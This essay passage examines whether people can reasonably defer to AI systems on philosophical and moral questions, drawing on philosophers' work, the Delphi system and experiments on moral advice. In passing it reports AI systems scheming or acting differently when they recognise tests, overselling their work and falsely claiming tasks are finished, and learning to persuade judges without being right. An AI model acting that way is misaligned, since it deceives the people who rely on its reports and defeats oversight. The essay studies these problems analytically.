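None of these tests would reveal a mistake that the best available judges also make. They also depend on the AI not scheming or otherwise behaving differently because it recognises a test. Greenblatt sets those problems aside in the essay, though he thinks scheming would account for most of the remaining risk at a careful developer with months to prepare.

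He says the decision to hand over the work depends on the alternatives, and he doesn't propose a fixed level of trust for it. If a more reckless developer were about to build a dangerous system, deferring might be the best option even with poor odds. A developer facing that threat could have good reason to let an AI act even if it had little reason to believe what the AI says. He says buying more time would be much better.

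### Reasoning as people would on reflection

Some of this work is philosophical and may have no correct answer. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, proposes a different standard in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He wants AIs to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases in ways that people would endorse on reflection. This requires both the ability and the disposition to reason this way. He expects advanced AIs to have the ability eventually, so he is mainly concerned about the disposition.

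His best example is manipulation. People recognise brainwashing as manipulative but disagree about emotional rhetoric. Ordinary ideas of manipulation offer little guidance for a highly capable AI that might be able to predict how a person would react to every possible way of presenting a choice. The AI could ask her what she considers acceptable, but her answer might change from yes to no depending on the wording, so the AI would first have to decide which wording was fair. Wording affects even experts, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed when they gave philosophers disaster dilemmas.

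On this standard, someone can have a reason to defer to an AI on an ethical question even if there are no objective moral facts. The AI would need to be better than she is at working out what she would conclude after careful thought. Preference-based training doesn't measure such conclusions directly, because it uses the choices judges make now, often within minutes. Later experience doesn't provide a clear check either. A forecaster eventually learns what happened, but philosophers can at most see which views gain support, and a view can gain support without being right.

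The same person might also reach different conclusions on reflection, depending on which arguments she meets first. Carlsmith accepts that different people might reach different answers on reflection, and doesn't say whose reflection should count. He thinks the problem is limited, because people make philosophical mistakes all the time and usually recover, and an AI can often ask for guidance. The dangerous mistakes are those that become permanent or, as with manipulation, damage people's ability to notice them.

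For training, he recommends examples of people applying a principle to a new situation they actually face, which he thinks are more useful than most academic papers. He also suggests letting AIs reflect on their principles in a contained setting and studying the conclusions they reach.

### Plausibility and skill from checkable fields

People would still have to choose which philosophical arguments to reward, and they would probably choose the ones they found convincing. An AI trained that way may learn to be convincing without getting better at philosophy, much as Wen and colleagues' programming model won more approval while its correctness barely changed. If unsound arguments became as persuasive as sound ones, we could not use a judge's approval to tell which were sound.

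Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks or tasks that are hard to check automatically.

Human philosophers also choose the ideas that seem most plausible to them, so plausibility can't be worthless. Relying on it becomes more dangerous when the AI producing the arguments is much more capable than the person judging them. One precaution is to train an AI another way and use plausibility only to look for errors afterwards. Because the training would not have rewarded the AI for persuading the judges, a developer would learn more from their doubts and approval.

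*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes Carl Shulman's plan for choosing an AI to trust on questions that nobody can check. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning, so that one might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. They would then trust the answers of whichever AI did best in mathematics, science and forecasting.

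The author's main reason for optimism is that evolution never selected people for philosophical skill, yet they acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence, and AIs might do the same. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and that AIs would probably come closer than humans even if they fell short. The analogy is less persuasive to anyone who doubts that people have much philosophical knowledge. Philosophers still disagree about most of the field's central questions.

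He also describes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognise better philosophy than it can produce, and a commenter on Forethought's site doubted that this is generally true. The ladder is also more vulnerable to the problem of plausibility than Shulman's plan, because the philosophers could pass on a weakness for elegant but unsound arguments to every later generation.

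Current models give some reason to doubt that skill carries over automatically from one task to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On the research proposals in *TASTE*, the best model that Baig and colleagues originally tested matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time. The two results come from different models, and the experts' preferences may be wrong, so the comparison is only suggestive.

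A deeper problem for Shulman's plan is that success in fields where answers can be checked may not depend on the parts of an AI's reasoning that matter in ethics. Two AIs could give identical answers in physics while one trusted its intuitions about killing and the other dismissed them as evolutionary leftovers. Their physics scores could not show which approach was better. The author accepts that a sound method might still fail if it starts from the wrong moral intuitions, but argues that no other plan does much better.

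One reader of the post replied that, besides extrapolating from scores, developers could ask whether the rules an AI reasons by seem sound in themselves. The author had suggested also testing AIs on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. Either check could help developers choose between the two AIs in the physics example, but both make human judgement part of the standard again.

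## Can disagreeing judges ground deference on moral questions?

A model trained on enough moral verdicts can predict fairly well what most people would say about a new case. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that nobody has a reason to defer to the model. The argument has three premises:

- Deferring to a source is reasonable only with evidence that it is reliable on questions of that kind.
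- Evidence of reliability requires an independent check.
- Moral judgement has no independent check.

If all three are true, pooled moral judgements only report opinion, and they have no authority over anyone who disagrees.

### Is there any check on moral judgement?

The philosopher Sarah McGrath defended much of this argument in 2008. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) describes her view that nobody can currently identify moral experts, because there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who is right. McGrath added that careful study has not brought philosophers into agreement.

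McGrath compares moral experts with weather apps in *Are there moral experts?*, an interview on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Anyone can test a forecast by going outside, but a person has to use her own moral judgement to decide whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, has better moral judgement than Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who gets lost less often, whereas someone with bad moral judgement will probably pick an adviser who shares her mistakes.

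Demanding a fully independent check would rule out even trust in human memory, since nobody can test memory without relying on it at some point. McGrath thinks that ethics differs from other fields in degree, and mentions two kinds of weak evidence. Unrest may be a sign that a society is unjust, but some unjust societies are stable. If you have often come to accept a friend's moral views after reflection, you have some reason to trust her where you still disagree, but you may have accepted them because she argues well. A model can also win a judge's approval this way without being right.

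It is easier to show that some judges are probably wrong. McGrath later conceded that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgement over their opponents', because money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' views. Sherman argues that people can still look for false information, bad arguments and obvious bias in current disputes. A developer could do the same and leave out judges who misread the facts or have a stake in the answer. But leaving them out wouldn't show that the remaining judges are probably right.

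One might respond by treating everyone's moral judgement as equally good. Sherman points out that this has an unsettling result. He tentatively thinks that human cloning is not inherently wrong, but he would have to become confident that it is, because large majorities of Americans think so.

A large majority justifies confidence in its answer only if the judges do better than chance and their mistakes are fairly independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. On moral questions, nobody can check whether the judges meet those conditions.

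### Moral risk and moral understanding

McGrath also wrote about why moral deference seems odd even when the source might be reliable. In one of her examples, a man sees nothing wrong with eating meat but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is immoral. That seems odd, but few people would find it strange if he turned left when she told him to because she has a better sense of direction.

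She calls the vegetarian's case pure moral deference, because he knows the same facts as his wife and relies only on her moral judgement. Accepting a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst is different, because the historian knows more about what each one did. Much of the moral advice people take from AI may be closer to the historian's case. Someone who asks a chatbot whether factory farming is wrong may mainly learn how farms treat animals, and developers can check whether that information is true.

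*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddity of moral deference by noting that deferring to an equal is strange in any field. Hills's (2013) survey of the debate, *Moral Testimony*, instead explains it in terms of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and apply the reason to similar cases. Being told the answer doesn't give her that ability. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

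This objection would apply even to an AI that was never wrong, so it does not depend on the sceptic's premises. It is also fairly limited, since Hills concludes that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. In an example she takes from Karen Jones, Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and Jones thinks he should trust the women who point it out. An AI could also explain its reasons, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that a more cooperative kind of testimony can pass on understanding.

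The philosopher David Enoch defends deference in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). According to the abstract of *Moral Deference*, he argues that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they are sometimes required to defer to a moral expert. Suppose a doctor wrongs 20% of her patients when she makes a certain kind of decision, and an adviser would wrong only 10%. If she relies on her own judgement for the sake of her moral understanding, she doubles her patients' risk of being wronged.

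Enoch's argument is a strong answer to Hills when a mistake would harm other people. It answers McGrath less well, because the doctor must already know that the adviser meets the accuracy condition.

Moral risk can still justify caution without that knowledge. Say someone thinks there is a 30% chance that eating meat is wrong, and then learns that a group of thoughtful judges condemns it. Suppose she thinks they would be twice as likely to condemn it if it were wrong as if it weren't. Her odds that it is wrong then rise from 3:7 to 6:7, or about a 46% chance. She still doesn't share the judges' view, since she thinks eating meat is probably fine, but if giving it up is easy for her, she may have good reason to do so.

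### What if there are no moral facts?

We have assumed so far that moral questions have correct answers. McGrath makes the same assumption and sees nothing wrong in principle with moral deference. If moral facts exist, judges' verdicts can be evidence about them, and the difficulty is finding out how good that evidence is.

Morality might instead depend on people's attitudes. Cultural relativists hold that an act is wrong in a society if that society's moral code forbids it. If they are right, a good survey of the society's members would be close to an answer key, and the sceptic would be mistaken that no check exists. But the survey would have to cover the right society, and a society's moral code may differ from its members' quick verdicts, which a change of wording can reverse. If what is wrong for you depends on your own values, you can learn from a crowd's verdict only if its members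 share those values.

Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses something like a plan rather than a belief that could be true or false, so judges seem to have nothing to be accurate about. McGrath replies that modern expressivists work hard to explain how people can still reason about morality and speak of moral truth. If they succeed, some people may still be better at moral reasoning than others.

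Error theorists hold that all ordinary moral claims are false. A verdict that something is wrong would then be false even if every judge agreed. But error theory doesn't support someone who rejects an AI's moral advice and trusts her own judgement instead. Hills observes that if there were no moral truth or justified moral belief, the appropriate response would be to stop making moral judgements.

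### Delphi

In 2021, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Delphi, a system that people could ask for moral verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

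The 1.7 million examples came from a smaller number of human decisions, because the team reworded situations in several ways and used a program to reverse some judgements. For example, the program reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to create a second statement that the model should reject.

In tests of Delphi, an answer counted as correct if it matched the label in the data or seemed plausible to crowdworkers. By that standard, Delphi was right on 92.8% of new examples from the same collection. GPT-3 was right on 60.2% with no examples to learn from and 82.8% with 30. When Delphi had to classify acts as good, bad or a matter of discretion, it was right 80.4% of the time. These results are good evidence that Delphi could predict ordinary opinion, even when that opinion was mistaken.

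Critics objected that Delphi's answers read as moral advice, since Delphi replied "It's wrong" rather than "Most of our annotators would call this wrong". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) treats Delphi as a model that makes moral judgements, and quotes the scholar Mike Ananny's line that ethical inquiry is "not a test to be passed or a culture to be interrogated". It also criticises averaging people's judgements, arguing that this leads to contradictions.

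Averaging can indeed produce contradictions even if every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges consider these statements:

| | Animal suffering matters | If it matters, eating meat is wrong | Eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained on the majority's answers would learn a position that none of the three judges holds. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral philosophy, cites a related criticism that such training mixes conflicting values without making explicit which ones it encodes.

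Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi is descriptive: it predicts people's moral judgements. They compare it to half of a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who worked both upwards from people's judgements and downwards from principles of justice. Delphi lacks the downward half, in which principles can overrule a widely held belief.

This is a fair account of what the training could achieve, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. People used the public demo more than four million times, and users who typed in a dilemma received a verdict with no indication of whose opinion it predicted. The researchers also called the dataset a "moral textbook" and used Delphi to guide a story-writing program. When another program follows Delphi's predictions, they work as rules, even if the researchers meant them as descriptions.

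### Do people defer to AI moral advice?

Whether the wording of a verdict matters depends partly on how people use the verdict. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable but were not noticeably more persuaded by him.

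In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI adviser about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the adviser to give useless advice, such as telling a person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. People rated this adviser far lower. Its bad record should have made them more cautious, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced them at least as much as the good adviser's did.

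The third experiment tested whether people were responding to reasons. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option. Some also read plausible reasons for it, others read only a restatement of the dilemma, and the rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about seven points towards the selfish option. Plausible reasons did not work significantly better, while absurd ones moved people about seven points the other way.

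Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and stop deferring when they notice something obviously wrong with it. They also report that Krügel and colleagues independently found that adding a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice about a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive.

The evidence for deference is good but not conclusive. The published averages suggest that people moved about ten points when given plausible reasons and seven without them, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. The version without reasons also reminded people that the laptop could sell for $300, the main reason to break the promise, so some participants may have been weighing that reason again instead of deferring.

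If the conclusion is right, people often treat a model's moral verdict as advice, whether or not its developers intended it that way. Showing the model's reasons would offer limited protection, because people may only check that the reasons aren't ridiculous.

### Fair procedures

McGrath distinguishes a physicist's authority, which comes from knowledge, from a legislature's, which comes from the right to decide. The sceptical argument concerns only the first kind, so even if it succeeds, it need not show that people may ignore a fair decision.

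Suppose a town votes 55% to 45% to build a swimming pool instead of a library. A resident who voted for the library can have good reason to pay her share for the pool. She doesn't have to believe the pool was the better choice, and she can campaign to reverse the decision next year.

Political philosophers disagree about where this reason comes from. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases it on equality. People's interests conflict, and everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own concerns. Giving each person an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see. Someone who overrides the result because she thinks she knows better puts her judgement above everyone else's. For the same reason, a majority loses its authority when it denies some people equal standing.

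David Estlund agrees that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule, but he thinks fairness alone is not enough, since a coin toss would also give everyone an equal chance. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that a procedure must also tend to do better than chance, on grounds acceptable to all reasonable points of view. This brings back part of the sceptic's problem, because someone must show that the procedure beats chance. But showing that takes much less than identifying individual moral experts, and general evidence that democracies avoid famines and other obvious disasters might be enough.

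Iason Gabriel applied this kind of thinking to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and that they don't need to find the true moral theory. The principles might come from values that many traditions already share, from asking what people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or from a vote.

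Seeking a fair decision is a better aim than trying to extract moral truth from a crowd's answers. It still depends on the moral claim that people should respect fair decisions, so it would not persuade an error theorist, who thinks all moral claims are false. An error theorist might have only practical reasons to comply, such as avoiding endless conflict.

### Do paid judges have the right to decide?

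Most preference-based training doesn't resemble a fair vote. The 40 contractors whose feedback helped train InstructGPT had no mandate to represent its users. The developer writes the instructions, decides which questions to ask and can discard answers it considers unreliable. People affected by the result usually have no vote and no way to appeal.

Twelve jurors can have authority over a defendant even though they are few and may receive a small payment, so pay and small numbers aren't the main problem. But a court typically selects jurors from the public under known rules and tells them what they are deciding. They hear both sides and discuss the case, and the defendant can usually appeal.

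A contractor who compares two answers about assisted dying may know that her choice will help train a model, but she cannot know what general rule she is supporting, even if the developer tells her exactly how it will use her choice. She sees only two answers and may choose the clearer one. The reward model then applies whatever it has learned to questions she never saw. Her choice differs in this way from a vote on a ballot proposal, because the ballot states the proposal, even if some voters misunderstand it.

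One could reply that a company doesn't need a democratic mandate to design its own product, just as a newspaper can choose its editorial line without polling its readers, who are free to buy another paper. A developer therefore has some right to decide how its model behaves, within the law. That right comes from its control of the product, so the contractors' verdicts add little to it. The argument is also weaker if a few companies' models shape the advice that most people receive, or if a government uses a model to make decisions about people who can't choose another.

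A developer could run a much fairer process by selecting a representative group of the people a policy affects, telling them what they are deciding, giving them time to hear opposing arguments, publishing the resulting rule and letting others challenge it. If the group decided that a chatbot should present both sides of the debate on assisted dying, users who wanted it to take a side could have a reason to accept that policy, but they would have no new reason to think the two sides were equally good.

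Even a fair vote has authority only over questions that people need to settle together. A country needs one rule on whether people with mild dementia may drive, and a son who thinks the rule is too lax can still have reason to accept it. If it allows his 84-year-old father to drive, the son must still decide whether to ask him for the keys. A model can tell him what most judges would advise, and their advice may be worth considering, but a majority among paid strangers does not oblige him to follow it or believe it is right.
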